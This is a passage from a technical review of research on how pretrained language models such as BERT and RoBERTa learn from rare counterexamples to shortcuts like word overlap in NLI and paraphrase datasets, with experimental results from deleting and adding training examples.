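These sets do contain more exceptions than MNLI as a whole. Across MNLI, the average Jaccard index is 0.33 for entailment pairs and 0.22 for the rest. Among the examples forgotten by the model that ignores word order, it is 0.26 for entailment and 0.30 for the rest, so the usual correlation is reversed. Among BERT-base's forgettable examples, both averages are 0.26.

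A shortcut based on negative words shows the same effect. In MNLI, 31.5% of contradiction pairs have a word such as "not" or "never" in the hypothesis, compared with 10.4% of other pairs. In the forgettable set from the model that ignores word order, the figures are 9.9% and 11.5%. So Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found exceptions to two shortcuts without specifying either shortcut. But these figures are averages over large sets, and even if all 727 of Tu and colleagues' pairs were among the 63,390 examples, they would make up little more than 1%.

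Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues preferred small models for finding forgettable examples, partly because small models memorize less. A large model can fit an exception early and keep classifying it correctly, so the exception isn't counted as forgettable. The researchers also considered ranking examples by their loss at the end of training, but that requires a cut-off, and finding the best one would mean using the challenge set.

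Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, compared three more methods, all based on RoBERTa-base:

- **Low confidence.** They recorded the probability the model gave to the correct label after each epoch and averaged it over training. The examples with the lowest averages count as exceptions.
- **Failure on partial input.** They trained the model on the hypothesis alone, so it could only succeed by using clues in the hypothesis's wording. The examples with the lowest average confidence again count as exceptions.
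- **Minority label in a cluster.** They grouped the training examples into ten clusters according to the model's internal representations. Any example whose label differs from the most common one in its cluster counts as an exception.

The clustering method determines how many examples count as exceptions, which for MNLI was 21% of the training set. Reif and Schwartz then set the cut-offs for the other two methods to give the same number.

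| Method | Exceptions found in MNLI |
|---|---|
| Full overlap, McCoy and colleagues | 261 |
| Full overlap, Tu and colleagues | 727 |
| Forgotten by BERT-base | 17,748 |
| Forgotten by a small model that ignores word order | 63,390 |
| Low confidence, partial input or cluster minority | 82,829 each |

The methods in the last row pick out different examples, even though the totals match. RoBERTa-large, trained on all of MNLI, scored 90.4% on ordinary test examples. It scored 59.9% on test examples chosen by low confidence, 71.9% on those chosen by cluster minorities and 79.7% on those chosen by partial input.

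Partial input is the least suitable method for word overlap, because overlap is a relation between two sentences and a model that sees only the hypothesis cannot detect it. Reif and Schwartz acknowledge that the examples this method selects may still contain shortcuts that depend on both sentences.

Cluster minorities include counterexamples to word overlap, since training without them made RoBERTa-large much worse on HANS, but they also include many other examples. RoBERTa-large did worst on the cluster minorities whose correct label is entailment, at 51.4%, whereas it gets nearly all the entailment examples in HANS right. On two newer NLI datasets, the same procedure would have labelled more than 40% of training examples as minorities, so Reif and Schwartz counted only the examples with the rarest label in each cluster there.

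Low confidence and forgetting have a different weakness as signs of a counterexample, because an example can also be hard when it is ambiguous or mislabelled, with no shortcut involved. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues note that QQP has noisy labels, and a model that has learned the task well should keep being marked wrong on a mislabelled pair.

These methods are useful when nobody knows which shortcuts a dataset contains. A named shortcut is better for testing Tu and colleagues' explanation, because if counterexamples are defined as the examples a weaker model does poorly on, we would expect a stronger model to do better on them anyway.

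### The explanation in four steps

Tu and colleagues' argument can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. The training set contains some counterexamples to the shortcut.
2. Larger models, and models pretrained on more text, generalize better from these counterexamples to new examples of the same kind.
3. Without the counterexamples, the advantage of these models on the challenge set disappears.
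4. Therefore the advantage is not extrapolation.

Extrapolation here means following the intended rule when no training example separates it from the shortcut. Both rules then fit the training data equally well, so something other than the labels, such as the model's architecture or pretraining, must determine which one it adopts. Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining does not make the model more likely to adopt the intended rule in this case, writing that pretrained models "do not enable *extrapolation* to unseen patterns".

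The counts above support the first premise, provided enough of the counterexamples are of a useful kind. We can test the third premise by removing counterexamples, but the test needs care because "without the counterexamples" could mean without the 727 pairs with full overlap or without the 25,000 pairs with the most overlap. If we remove only the 727 pairs, a model can still learn from non-entailment pairs in which nine out of ten words overlap.

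The second premise is the hardest to establish, because counterexamples can affect a model in two ways. They discourage the shortcut, because a model that follows it gets them wrong. They can also teach the model what to do instead, such as checking which noun is the subject. Removing the counterexamples removes both effects, so if the model's HANS score then drops, that shows the model needed them, but not that it learned grammar-based inference from them. They may only have led BERT to use grammar it already knew, as McCoy and colleagues suspected.

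### Three rival explanations

A rival explanation is that pretraining gives larger models a preference for the intended rule. *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (2019) comes close to this view. It attributes the success of two large models, BERT-large and MT-DNN, on HANS to larger models learning sentence structure "more deeply", and does not mention counterexamples. It also notes that BERT-large was less accurate than the other models on the entailment examples, and takes this as a sign that the model followed the shortcut less blindly.

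Neither point is strong evidence for a preference. A model can lose accuracy on entailment examples just by becoming less certain, as BERT-base did in Bandel and colleagues' experiments. A model can also encode information about sentence structure without using it, as BERT-base's results on HANS suggest. Support for this rival explanation would have to come from a larger model that followed the intended rule even though its training data didn't favor that rule over the shortcut. The best evidence so far is Mosbach and colleagues' finding that some large OPT models did well on HANS after training on only 16 examples.

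A second possibility is that larger models memorize the exceptions. A model with enough parameters could store the correct labels of a few hundred unusual pairs and apply the shortcut to everything else. Its training loss on the counterexamples would fall to nearly zero, as it would if the model had learned the intended rule.

Memorization alone can't explain a higher score on HANS, because the HANS sentences are new to the model. It is still a serious objection to the second premise, because a model can fit the counterexamples without learning from them. Tu and colleagues list why pretrained models do not overfit to the counterexamples as an open question. The experiments that bear on memorization mostly give the counterexamples more weight in training.

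Finally, larger models may simply be more accurate on every kind of example. Non-entailment pairs with high overlap would then be one difficult group among many, and the improvement on them would not need an explanation specific to shortcuts.

Tu and colleagues' wording is closer to this view. They sum up their removal results by saying that pretraining improves accuracy on challenge sets by "improving the i.i.d. accuracy on minority groups". I.i.d. stands for "independent and identically distributed", so the phrase means in-distribution accuracy on rare kinds of training example. On this reading, HANS mostly tests how well a model has learned one rare part of MNLI, and a high score shows better ordinary learning.

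A uniform improvement with model size can't fully explain the word-overlap results. After one epoch, RoBERTa-large and RoBERTa-base had similar accuracy on MNLI but very different accuracy on the HANS pairs where the lexical overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer. A uniform improvement may be enough to explain the reading comprehension results, where larger models also had higher ordinary accuracy.

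Accuracy on a minority group also depends on how narrowly the group is defined. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues split MNLI's test pairs into those with above-average and below-average word overlap, measured by Jaccard index. BERT-base scored 85.5% on non-entailment pairs with high overlap and 84.6% on those with low overlap. By this broad definition, the counterexamples to word overlap were no harder than other non-entailment pairs, though the same kind of model does badly on HANS. It did worst on entailment pairs with low overlap, at 76.0%. If robustness on HANS comes from in-distribution accuracy on a minority group, that group must be much narrower than this.

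A version of this rival fits the RoBERTa results better. Suppose a larger model needs fewer examples to learn any pattern. Both models then have enough examples of common patterns and score about the same on them, but only the larger model has enough examples of rare patterns, so it scores higher on those. Tu and colleagues' explanation is then a special case of larger models needing fewer examples, and larger models should have a similar advantage on rare patterns that don't contradict any shortcut.

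### What each explanation predicts

Experimenters can remove counterexamples from a training set, add new ones or upweight those already there. The table compares how a smaller and a larger model should perform on a challenge set such as HANS after each change. Most of these predictions are inferences from the explanations, whose supporters did not publish them in advance.

| Explanation | Counterexamples removed | New counterexamples added | Existing counterexamples upweighted |
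|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models generalize better from counterexamples | The larger model loses its lead | Both improve, and the larger model needs fewer | Both improve, unless they have already learned all they can from these examples |
| Pretraining supplies a preference for the intended rule | The larger model keeps most of its lead | The smaller model catches up, and the larger one gains little | The smaller model gains more than the larger one |
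| Larger models memorize exceptions | Scores hardly change | Scores rise only on close copies of the new examples | Training loss falls faster, but scores hardly change |
| Larger models are more accurate on every group | Both get worse, and the larger model keeps its usual lead | Both improve, and the larger model keeps its usual lead | Both improve, and the larger model keeps its usual lead |

Removing counterexamples from the training data is the best test of a preference from pretraining, because only a model with such a preference should do well without them. Adding or upweighting counterexamples is a better test of memorization, as long as the challenge set contains sentence structures not found in training.

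The explanations are compatible. Pretraining might give a model a preference for the intended rule that is too weak to overcome the shortcut alone, but strong enough that a few counterexamples lead the model to adopt the rule. Such a model would fail if all the counterexamples were removed, as Tu and colleagues predict, but its success with them would still be partly due to pretraining.

Removing every counterexample can also eliminate the larger model's lead simply because both models follow the shortcut completely and score close to zero on the contradicting examples. Training with intermediate numbers of counterexamples is more informative. If larger models generalize better from counterexamples, their lead should be small when there are none, grow when there are a few, and shrink when there are enough for the smaller model to learn from too. If larger models have a strong preference for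 the intended rule, their lead should be largest when there are no counterexamples.

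## Removing counterexamples from the training set

If pretrained models do well on HANS because they learn from the counterexamples in MNLI, they should do badly once those examples are gone. Tu and colleagues tested this by deleting counterexamples and fine-tuning the models again.

### Deleting high-overlap pairs from MNLI

Researchers sorted the neutral and contradiction pairs in the MNLI training set by word overlap. They deleted pairs with full overlap first, then pairs with one or more new words. They fine-tuned each model on the remaining data, tested it on HANS, and repeated this with more pairs deleted. As a control, they deleted equal numbers of training examples at random.

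Deleting random examples didn't lower the models' accuracy on HANS, but deleting high-overlap pairs significantly lowered every model's accuracy. The pretrained models scored between 62.5% and 77.1% when trained on all of MNLI. With 6.4% of the training set deleted this way, most of them scored close to 50%, about the same as models with no pretraining. RoBERTa-large held up slightly better than the others.

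It is unclear what the 6.4% is a share of. The published text has "6.4% of counterexamples", but the figure caption describes the deletions as a small fraction of the training data. The caption is much more plausible, because 6.4% of the 727 counterexamples with full overlap would be 47 pairs, leaving 680 in the training set. As a share of the whole training set, 6.4% is about 25,000 pairs. It could also be a share of all non-entailment pairs, which make up about two-thirds of MNLI, and would then be about 17,000 pairs.

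On either plausible reading, Tu and colleagues deleted far more than the 727 full-overlap pairs before most models' accuracy fell to chance. If the caption is right, they deleted about one training example in sixteen. The pairs that contradict the strict word-overlap rule can fairly be called rare, but not everything deleted in this experiment can.

Most of the deleted pairs had at least one word in the hypothesis that was not in the premise, and models classify such pairs much more accurately. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on MNLI for three epochs and tested them on SNLI pairs, grouped by the percentage of hypothesis words found in the premise. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the groups.

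| Overlap | BERT-base, entailment | BERT-base, non-entailment | RoBERTa-base, entailment | RoBERTa-base, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.7 | 13.3 | 99.7 | 17.6 |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2 | 91.9 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| Above 0% to under 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 | 68.6 | 96.0 |

Accuracy on non-entailment pairs drops sharply only when the overlap is complete. The models also mislabel many entailment pairs that share few words as non-entailment. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022), models fine-tuned on MNLI similarly got 93.6% of held-out MNLI non-entailment pairs with more than 80% overlap right, but only 56.2% of the non-entailment pairs in HANS. HANS also requires knowledge of constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and adverbs like "probably".

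Some of the pairs that a model finds easy may contain useful evidence about word order along with an unrelated new word, which would explain why losing them hurts the model on HANS. Deleting them also strengthens the general association between overlap and entailment, so a model that only follows this tendency makes fewer mistakes in training. Most of the damage may also have come from deleting the full-overlap pairs, which were removed first. Deleting only the partial-overlap pairs and keeping the 727 full-overlap pairs would show how much each group contributes.

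### Multi-task learning and 228 question pairs

Tu and colleagues ran another deletion test on the paraphrase data, this time removing only a few hundred examples. The test was part of a study of multi-task learning, which fine-tunes one model on several labelled datasets at once. The datasets share the pretrained model, but each has its own output layer. Training lowers the sum of the average losses on the datasets. The target dataset is the one whose task they want to improve, and the others are auxiliary.

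The auxiliary datasets were SNLI, QQP and PAWS when MNLI was the target. They were MNLI, SNLI and HANS when QQP was the target. The table compares accuracy on the challenge set with and without the auxiliary data.

| Target and challenge set | Model | Target only | With auxiliary data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, tested on HANS | BERT-base | 62.5 | 68.2 |
| | RoBERTa-base | 74.1 | 72.8 |
| | RoBERTa-large | 77.1 | 75.7 |
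| QQP, tested on PAWS-QQP | BERT-base | 36.1 | 45.9 |
| | RoBERTa-base | 42.6 | 51.7 |

The auxiliary data helped BERT-base on HANS but did not help either RoBERTa model. Both RoBERTa models did slightly worse, but the losses are within the variation between runs. Tu and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa already generalizes well enough from MNLI's counterexamples without extra data. Almost all of BERT-base's gain was on lexical overlap, where its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.5%. It gained only 0.4 points on subsequences, for which MNLI has few counterexamples.

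The auxiliary datasets could help by supplying counterexamples, or by making the model better at learning from those in the target dataset. To find out which, Tu and colleagues left out one auxiliary dataset at a time. For BERT-base with QQP as the target, leaving out HANS lowered the PAWS-QQP score by 0.6 points, leaving out SNLI lowered it by 1.7, and leaving out MNLI lowered it by 3.6. HANS was the least useful of the three, even though it has 15,000 pairs that contradict the word-overlap shortcut. With MNLI as the target, leaving out PAWS lowered the HANS score by 3.6 points, while leaving out ordinary QQP questions lowered it by 5.0.

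They then kept all the datasets but deleted the counterexamples from QQP or from MNLI. The QQP counterexamples were the 228 non-paraphrase pairs with complete word overlap. The results are again for BERT-base with QQP as the target.

| Deleted from training | QQP | PAWS-QQP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.3 | 45.9 |
| 228 random pairs from QQP | 91.3 | 44.3 |
| 228 counterexamples from QQP | 91.3 | 38.2 |
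| 727 random pairs from MNLI | 91.4 | 45.0 |
| 727 counterexamples from MNLI | 91.3 | 44.3 |

The 228 counterexamples are only 0.06% of QQP, but deleting them lowered BERT-base's accuracy by 7.7 points. Deleting the same number of examples at random lowered it by 1.6 points, which is probably noise, since the scores with nothing deleted had a standard deviation of 2.1. The 6.1-point difference between the two deletions is statistically significant over five runs and amounts to about 41 of the 677 test pairs. If BERT-base got nearly all the paraphrases right both before and after the counterexamples were deleted, its accuracy on the non-paraphrases fell from about 25% to about 14%.

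The QQP result is better evidence than the MNLI test that a model can learn from very few counterexamples, because the examples deleted from QQP were rare. Accuracy on ordinary QQP questions didn't change, so testing only on those would have missed the loss.

Deleting MNLI's 727 counterexamples had about the same effect on paraphrase identification as deleting 727 random MNLI pairs. Inference pairs that contradict the word-overlap shortcut apparently do little to discourage the similar shortcut in paraphrase identification, even when one model learns both tasks. Counterexamples may therefore help mainly on their own task.

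Tu and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that multi-task learning works mainly by improving generalization from counterexamples in the target dataset. Without the 228 counterexamples, multi-task learning scored 38.2%, only slightly more than the 36.1% of BERT-base trained on QQP alone. But the QQP-only model had the 228 counterexamples in its training data. The right comparison is with a model trained on QQP alone without them, which might score lower.

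Without the auxiliary data or the counterexamples, a model could score as low as about 28%, the score for calling every pair a paraphrase. In that case the auxiliary data would still add about 10 points without the counterexamples, as much as with them. The deletion test shows that the counterexamples matter to a model trained on several tasks, but not how much of the benefit of multi-task learning depends on them. It also used only BERT-base, so it doesn't directly test the effect of model size.

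### Training on the examples that fit the biases

Reif and Schwartz deleted many more examples from MNLI without choosing a shortcut in advance. They used their clustering method, which counts an example as an exception if its label differs from the most common label in its cluster. Deleting every exception left 309,873 pairs, or 79% of the training set. They trained RoBERTa-large on these pairs, on a random 79% of the training set, and on the full training set, with three runs each.

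| Training set | Ordinary MNLI test | Exceptions in MNLI test | HANS, fits shortcut | HANS, contradicts shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of MNLI | 90.4 | 71.9 | 99.8 | 56.5 |
| Random 79% | 90.3 | 71.9 | 99.8 | 55.7 |
| 79% without exceptions | 88.4 | 50.5 | 99.8 | 2.9 |

(The 88.4% is an average over all three of their methods for finding exceptions. The other figures in that row are for the clustering method.)

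RoBERTa-large correctly classified more than half of the HANS pairs that contradict the shortcut when trained on all of MNLI, but only 2.9% after the counterexamples were removed from its training set. That is comparable to the 2019 scores of Decomposable Attention and ESIM, which had none of RoBERTa's pretraining. Yet RoBERTa-large's ordinary MNLI accuracy fell by only about two points.

The random 79% of the training set would have excluded about 150 of the 727 counterexamples, but accuracy on the contradicting pairs fell by only 0.8 points. Losing a fifth of the counterexamples evidently has little effect on RoBERTa-large's accuracy on these pairs as long as the proportions in the training set stay the same.

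These results also suggest that larger models generalize from the exceptions rather than just memorizing them. RoBERTa-large's score on the contradicting HANS pairs depended heavily on having the exceptions in its training set, so training on them must have changed how it handled new sentences.

For QQP, the training set without exceptions had 82% of the original pairs. Reif and Schwartz tested RoBERTa-large on the Wikipedia version of PAWS, which has 8,000 test pairs. The model classified 17.7% of the non-paraphrases correctly after training on all of QQP, 13.4% after training on the random subset and 4.9% after training without the exceptions. In the last case, it labelled nearly all the non-paraphrases as paraphrases. The drop is smaller than the one on HANS because accuracy was already low after training on all of QQP, and random deletion may account for part of the drop.

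Reif and Schwartz repeated the experiment on two NLI datasets designed to contain fewer shortcuts. For ANLI (Adversarial NLI), people wrote examples over several rounds that were intended to fool BERT and RoBERTa. For WANLI, a language model wrote new examples modelled on difficult MNLI pairs, and crowdworkers revised and labelled them. They also tested DeBERTa-large, a more recent pretrained model. The table gives accuracy on the exceptions in each test set.

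| Dataset | RoBERTa-large, all data | RoBERTa-large, no exceptions | DeBERTa-large, all data | DeBERTa-large, no exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.9 | 50.5 | 74.3 | 57.5 |
| QQP | 73.5 | 31.3 | 77.6 | 36.8 |
| WANLI | 60.2 | 25.8 | 61.7 | 31.8 |
| ANLI | 44.3 | 12.3 | 58.3 | 21.4 |

Training on random subsets of the same size changed these scores by less than two points, whereas deleting the exceptions lowered them by an average of 32.5 points for RoBERTa-large and 31.1 for DeBERTa-large. On the exceptions in WANLI and ANLI, both models scored below the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three labels, because they had learned patterns from the remaining training data that gave the wrong answer on these examples. The models still depended on exceptions even when the data had been collected more carefully.

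The size of the loss depends on how the researchers choose the exceptions. When Reif and Schwartz instead deleted the examples to which RoBERTa-base gave the lowest confidence, the average loss on test examples chosen in the same way was 8.4 points for RoBERTa-large and 11.8 for DeBERTa-large. When the exceptions were examples that a model shown only part of the input got wrong, the losses were 16.2 and 15.4 points. In the clustering experiment, RoBERTa-large regained about half of what it had lost when they put a fifth of the exceptions back. Two methods for reducing bias without restoring any examples hardly helped.

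### Does the better model lose its lead?

If better pretrained models owe their advantage to learning from counterexamples, removing the counterexamples from the training set should shrink their lead over weaker models. Comparing DeBERTa-large with RoBERTa-large gives a rough check. After the removal, DeBERTa-large's lead on counterexamples grew from 2.4 to 7.0 points on MNLI, from 4.1 to 5.5 on QQP and from 1.5 to 6.0 on WANLI, but shrank from 14.0 to 9.1 on ANLI.

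DeBERTa-large seems to have some advantage on these examples even without seeing others like them in training. This is a problem for the strict version of the explanation, in which the better model has no advantage without counterexamples.

But the two models differ in architecture and pretraining, and both are "large" versions, so comparing them doesn't test the effect of size. Reif and Schwartz also used RoBERTa-base to find the exceptions, so the selected examples may be especially hard for another RoBERTa model. Clustering may also have missed some counterexamples to particular shortcuts, and DeBERTa-large could still have learned from those. The paper doesn't report DeBERTa-large's scores on HANS, which would make it easier to tell whether the model followed a particular rule.

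The MNLI experiment by Tu and colleagues is closer to what is needed because they varied both the model and the number of deleted pairs. The gap mostly disappeared at the 6.4% level. However, most of the models were probably following the shortcut almost completely by then, so their scores could hardly differ, whatever had caused the earlier differences.

RoBERTa-large led slightly at that level, perhaps because it needed fewer of the remaining counterexamples or because pretraining had given it a weak preference for the intended rule. It also has more parameters than BERT-base and was pretrained on more text, so even a clear lead over BERT-base would not show that size was the cause.

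A better experiment would take several sizes of one model, all pretrained on the same text, and fine-tune each several times with perhaps 0, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 700 counterexamples. The aim would be to find out how many counterexamples each size needs before it improves on HANS.

### What else changes when counterexamples are deleted

Deleting counterexamples removes useful examples, but it also makes the shortcut more accurate on the examples that remain. The lexical-overlap rule gives the right answer for 89% of the MNLI pairs with full overlap, according to McCoy and colleagues' count. Deleting the counterexamples raises that to 100%. Random deletion removes both kinds of pair in proportion, so the rule stays about 89% accurate.

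The random control therefore shows that the models didn't do worse just because they had less training data. It doesn't show whether they did worse because they lost useful examples or because the shortcut no longer made mistakes on the training set. The same ambiguity affects the opposite experiment, in which McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like examples to MNLI. They described the purpose as training on a dataset in which the shortcuts are less successful.

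The problem is most severe in the clustering experiment. After Reif and Schwartz deleted the exceptions from MNLI and QQP, every training example in a cluster had the same label, so a model could label the whole training set correctly just by recognizing each example's cluster. Their other two methods don't create such a perfect pattern, which may be one reason the losses were smaller.

A test of extrapolation requires a perfect shortcut, in the sense that the shortcut must never be wrong in training. A training set can meet this condition in two different ways. It can have about 2,000 pairs with full overlap, all labelled entailment, or no pairs with full overlap.

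With 2,000 such pairs, training repeatedly pushes the model towards entailment when all the words overlap, which may override a weak preference for the intended rule. Without them, the training set has no direct evidence about full overlap, and the same preference might be enough for the model to follow that rule. The deletion experiments all kept the supporting pairs, so they tested only the harder case.

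This distinction could help explain why RoBERTa-large and some of Mosbach and colleagues' large OPT models performed so differently on HANS. RoBERTa-large got almost none of the contradicting pairs right when it was trained without the exceptions. Those OPT models did well after training on 16 examples, which would rarely include a pair with full overlap. But they were also much larger than RoBERTa-large, so the type of training set may not be the only reason.

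Rajaee and colleagues also trained on small samples, but with BERT, and got the opposite result. They gave BERT each pair as a sentence with a blank between the premise and the hypothesis, which BERT filled in with "yes", "maybe" or "no". Before any training on labelled pairs, it correctly classified 57.5% of the supporting HANS pairs and 53.1% of the contradicting ones, so it had little bias in either direction. They then fine-tuned it on samples of different sizes from MNLI, and separately on samples with equal numbers of entailment and non-entailment pairs at each level of overlap.

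| Sample size | Ordinary sample, fits shortcut | Ordinary sample, contradicts | Balanced sample, fits shortcut | Balanced sample, contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 98.3 | 3.3 | 82.2 | 21.5 |
| 64 | 99.4 | 1.1 | 69.8 | 35.1 |
| 512 | 100.0 | 0.1 | 86.8 | 15.8 |

With ordinary samples, BERT learned the shortcut almost completely from 32 examples, few if any of which would have had full overlap. It probably learned that entailment pairs tend to share more words, and applied this to the HANS pairs, where the overlap is complete. So at least for BERT, a lack of full-overlap pairs did not prevent the shortcut.

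In the balanced samples, word overlap no longer predicted the label, and BERT predicted entailment less often on HANS. But its total accuracy stayed between 51% and 53% at every sample size, so the counterexamples weakened the shortcut without teaching BERT the intended rule for identifying entailment. Scores often varied by more than ten points between runs, and a few hundred examples may be too few for BERT to learn the rule.

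Deletion experiments could control for the shortcut's accuracy. One experiment could delete the supporting pairs with full overlap along with the counterexamples. If a larger model then did well on HANS, it would mean that the supporting pairs had been overriding its preference for the intended rule. Another could replace the counterexamples with an equal number that don't teach the relevant grammar, such as pairs in which only the premise has a "not". The shortcut would then be wrong as often as before, so any further loss of accuracy on HANS would have to come from the missing grammatical evidence.

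Another, smaller imbalance is that Tu and colleagues deleted high-overlap pairs only from the non-entailment class. Deleting 25,000 of them raises the share of entailment pairs in the training set from about 33% to about 36%, whereas random deletion leaves it about the same. This would make a model slightly more likely to predict entailment, but the change is far too small to explain a fall to chance on HANS.

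### Deleting counterexamples from a second round of training

Rajaee and colleagues also ran a deletion experiment that appears to contradict the others. They took BERT-base and RoBERTa-base models fine-tuned on all of MNLI and trained them further on about 66,000 "forgettable" examples, which they identified using Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues' method with a small model that ignores word order. They deleted different groups of examples from this second training set only. The table gives accuracy on the contradicting half of HANS.

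| Second round of training | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 48.2 |
| All forgettable examples | 55.9 | 69.7 |
| Without 782 non-entailment pairs with full overlap | 50.3 | 66.1 |
| Without 6,350 non-entailment pairs with at least 80% overlap | 51.1 | 60.8 |
| Without 1,801 entailment pairs with at most 20% overlap | 55.4 | 68.7 |

(The 782 pairs come from a subset of MNLI, yet outnumber the 727 that Tu and colleagues found in the whole of it, another sign of how much these counts depend on the details of the counting program.)

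The second round kept most of its benefit without the 782 counterexamples. BERT-base gained 21.0 points, compared with 26.6 from all the forgettable examples. Rajaee and colleagues conclude that counterexamples are not the main reason the method works, and they ask how models extrapolate to patterns they haven't seen in training.

The counterexamples mattered more than this conclusion suggests. Rajaee and colleagues emphasize the total HANS score. When they deleted the 782 pairs, it fell by only 2.1 points for BERT-base and rose by 0.2 for RoBERTa-base. But accuracy on the supporting half went up, which hid part of the loss on the contradicting half. Those 782 pairs were just over 1% of the second training set, but about a fifth of BERT-base's gain on the contradicting half depended on them. For RoBERTa-base, deleting the 6,350 pairs removed about two-fifths of the gain. Deleting 1,801 low-overlap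 entailment pairs made very little difference to either model.

More importantly, both models had already trained on every counterexample in the first round. They may have learned something useful then, and the second round may only have made them use it more consistently. So this experiment can't show that the models would have done well without ever seeing the counterexamples.

This result suggests that a training set can weaken the shortcut without many full-overlap counterexamples. Across all the forgettable examples, non-entailment pairs have slightly more word overlap than entailment pairs, the reverse of the pattern in MNLI, and deleting 782 of the 66,000 pairs would hardly change that. The models could therefore have relied less on the shortcut because overlap no longer predicted entailment in the second round, even without examples like those in HANS.

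### Testing larger models

These deletion experiments used models with a few hundred million parameters, so their results may not hold for models with billions. The method is easy to apply at that scale. Zhang and Pavlick fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, which is about twenty times the size of RoBERTa-large, on MNLI and tested it on HANS. Researchers could repeat the fine-tuning twice, first deleting only the full-overlap counterexamples from MNLI, then deleting the full-overlap entailment pairs too. By Zhang and Pavlick's count, the two groups together make up only about 0.6% of the training data. Comparing the two results would show whether a model of this size can follow the intended rule without counterexamples, and whether keeping the entailment pairs that support the shortcut makes a difference.

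## Adding new counterexamples

Deleting counterexamples shows that models depend on them, but it doesn't show how many a model needs or how well what it learns from one kind of sentence generalizes to others. Researchers can study both questions by adding new counterexamples to a training set and testing the model on sentence structures they left out.

### Training on HANS-like examples

McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new pairs from the thirty HANS templates, excluding any pair that appears in HANS itself, and added them to MNLI, making the training set about 8% larger. Half of the new pairs contradict the shortcut, so the number of counterexamples rose from 261 to more than 15,000. The word-overlap rule's accuracy on the training set's full-overlap pairs fell from 89% to about 53%.

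They trained the same four models on the enlarged set. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its three middle columns cover the half of HANS that contradicts the shortcut.

| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | MNLI before | MNLI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 26 | 74 | 100 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| ESIM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 77.3 | 77.6 |
| SPINN | 90 | 100 | 100 | 67.0 | 63.9 |
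| BERT-base | 100 | 100 | 100 | 84.1 | 84.4 |

Every model scored at least 92% on the supporting half. DA still did badly on lexical overlap because it ignores word order, and adding more examples can't change that.

ESIM matched BERT's perfect score on the half of HANS that contradicts the shortcut, without BERT's pretraining. Evidently, a model doesn't need pretraining to do well on HANS if counterexamples are plentiful. This fits Tu and colleagues' explanation that pretraining helps when counterexamples are rare. But the new pairs came from the same templates as the test pairs, so both models may have learned thirty sentence patterns and their labels instead of a general rule.

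### Templates left out of training

To separate these possibilities, McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments with each model. In each one, they left six of the thirty templates out of the added data and tested the model on those six, so that every template was left out once.

Averaged over all the withheld templates, BERT's accuracy on contradicting pairs was 56%, up from 12% after training on MNLI alone. Its accuracy on supporting pairs fell from 98% to 73%, because part of what it learned was to predict entailment less often. Overall accuracy therefore rose only from 55% to 64%.

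These averages include both near-perfect transfer and complete failure. The table shows five sentence structures that each have an entailed and a non-entailed version. "Before" means training on MNLI alone, and "after" means training on MNLI plus the other templates.

| Withheld structure | Entailed, before | Entailed, after | Not entailed, before | Not entailed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverb at the start | 100 | 96 | 8 | 84 |
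| Relative clause | 99 | 100 | 18 | 84 |
| Prepositional phrase | 100 | 100 | 25 | 97 |
| Clause after "because", "if" or "unless" | 100 | 3 | 50 | 100 |
| Passive | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The adverbs are the best evidence of rule learning. "Certainly the lawyers advised the manager" entails that the lawyers advised the manager, whereas "Probably the artists saw the authors" doesn't entail that the artists saw the authors. A model that had only become less likely to predict entailment would have failed on "certainly". None of the added pairs began with an adverb, so BERT must have already learned the difference from pretraining or from MNLI. The added pairs led it to use that distinction.

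That reluctance seems to explain the fourth row. BERT got every non-entailed pair with "if" or "unless" right, but it rejected nearly every entailed pair with "because".

BERT failed on the passives for another reason. McCoy and colleagues withheld the two versions in separate experiments. When they withheld the entailed passives, the non-entailed ones were still in the training set, and BERT's accuracy on the entailed version fell from 100% to 0%. They suggest that it had learned to treat any passive premise as a sign of non-entailment. When they withheld the non-entailed passives instead, BERT saw only entailed ones and got none of the non-entailed ones right. So a counterexample can teach a new shortcut if the training set has no similar sentence with the other label.

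These experiments also gave the same counterexamples to a pretrained model, BERT, and a model without pretraining, ESIM. ESIM got 35% of the withheld contradicting pairs right, compared with BERT's 56%, and the two were about equal on the supporting pairs (71% and 73%). On non-entailed relative clauses, ESIM scored 4% and BERT 84%. Since both models had perfectly learned the templates they were shown, this is fairly direct evidence that pretrained models generalize better from counterexamples. However, BERT's architecture also differs from ESIM's, and its accuracy on parts of HANS varies widely between runs, so a single score on one template could be far off.

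McCoy and colleagues then tested BERT on a dataset that Dasgupta and colleagues had built in 2018 from comparatives such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog". HANS has no comparatives and uses different vocabulary. Training on the full set of HANS-like pairs raised BERT's accuracy on examples that contradict the shortcut from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. Accuracy on examples that support the shortcut stayed at 100%, so here BERT did not simply switch to predicting non-entailment. McCoy and colleagues think long sentences benefited less because most HANS sentences are short.

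### A few hundred swapped sentences

In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) used far fewer than thirty thousand examples, between 101 and 1,215. They were testing the hypothesis that BERT already represents the necessary grammar but doesn't learn from MNLI to use it. If so, a few examples of one construction should help with others as well. If BERT doesn't represent the grammar, it should need many examples of each construction.

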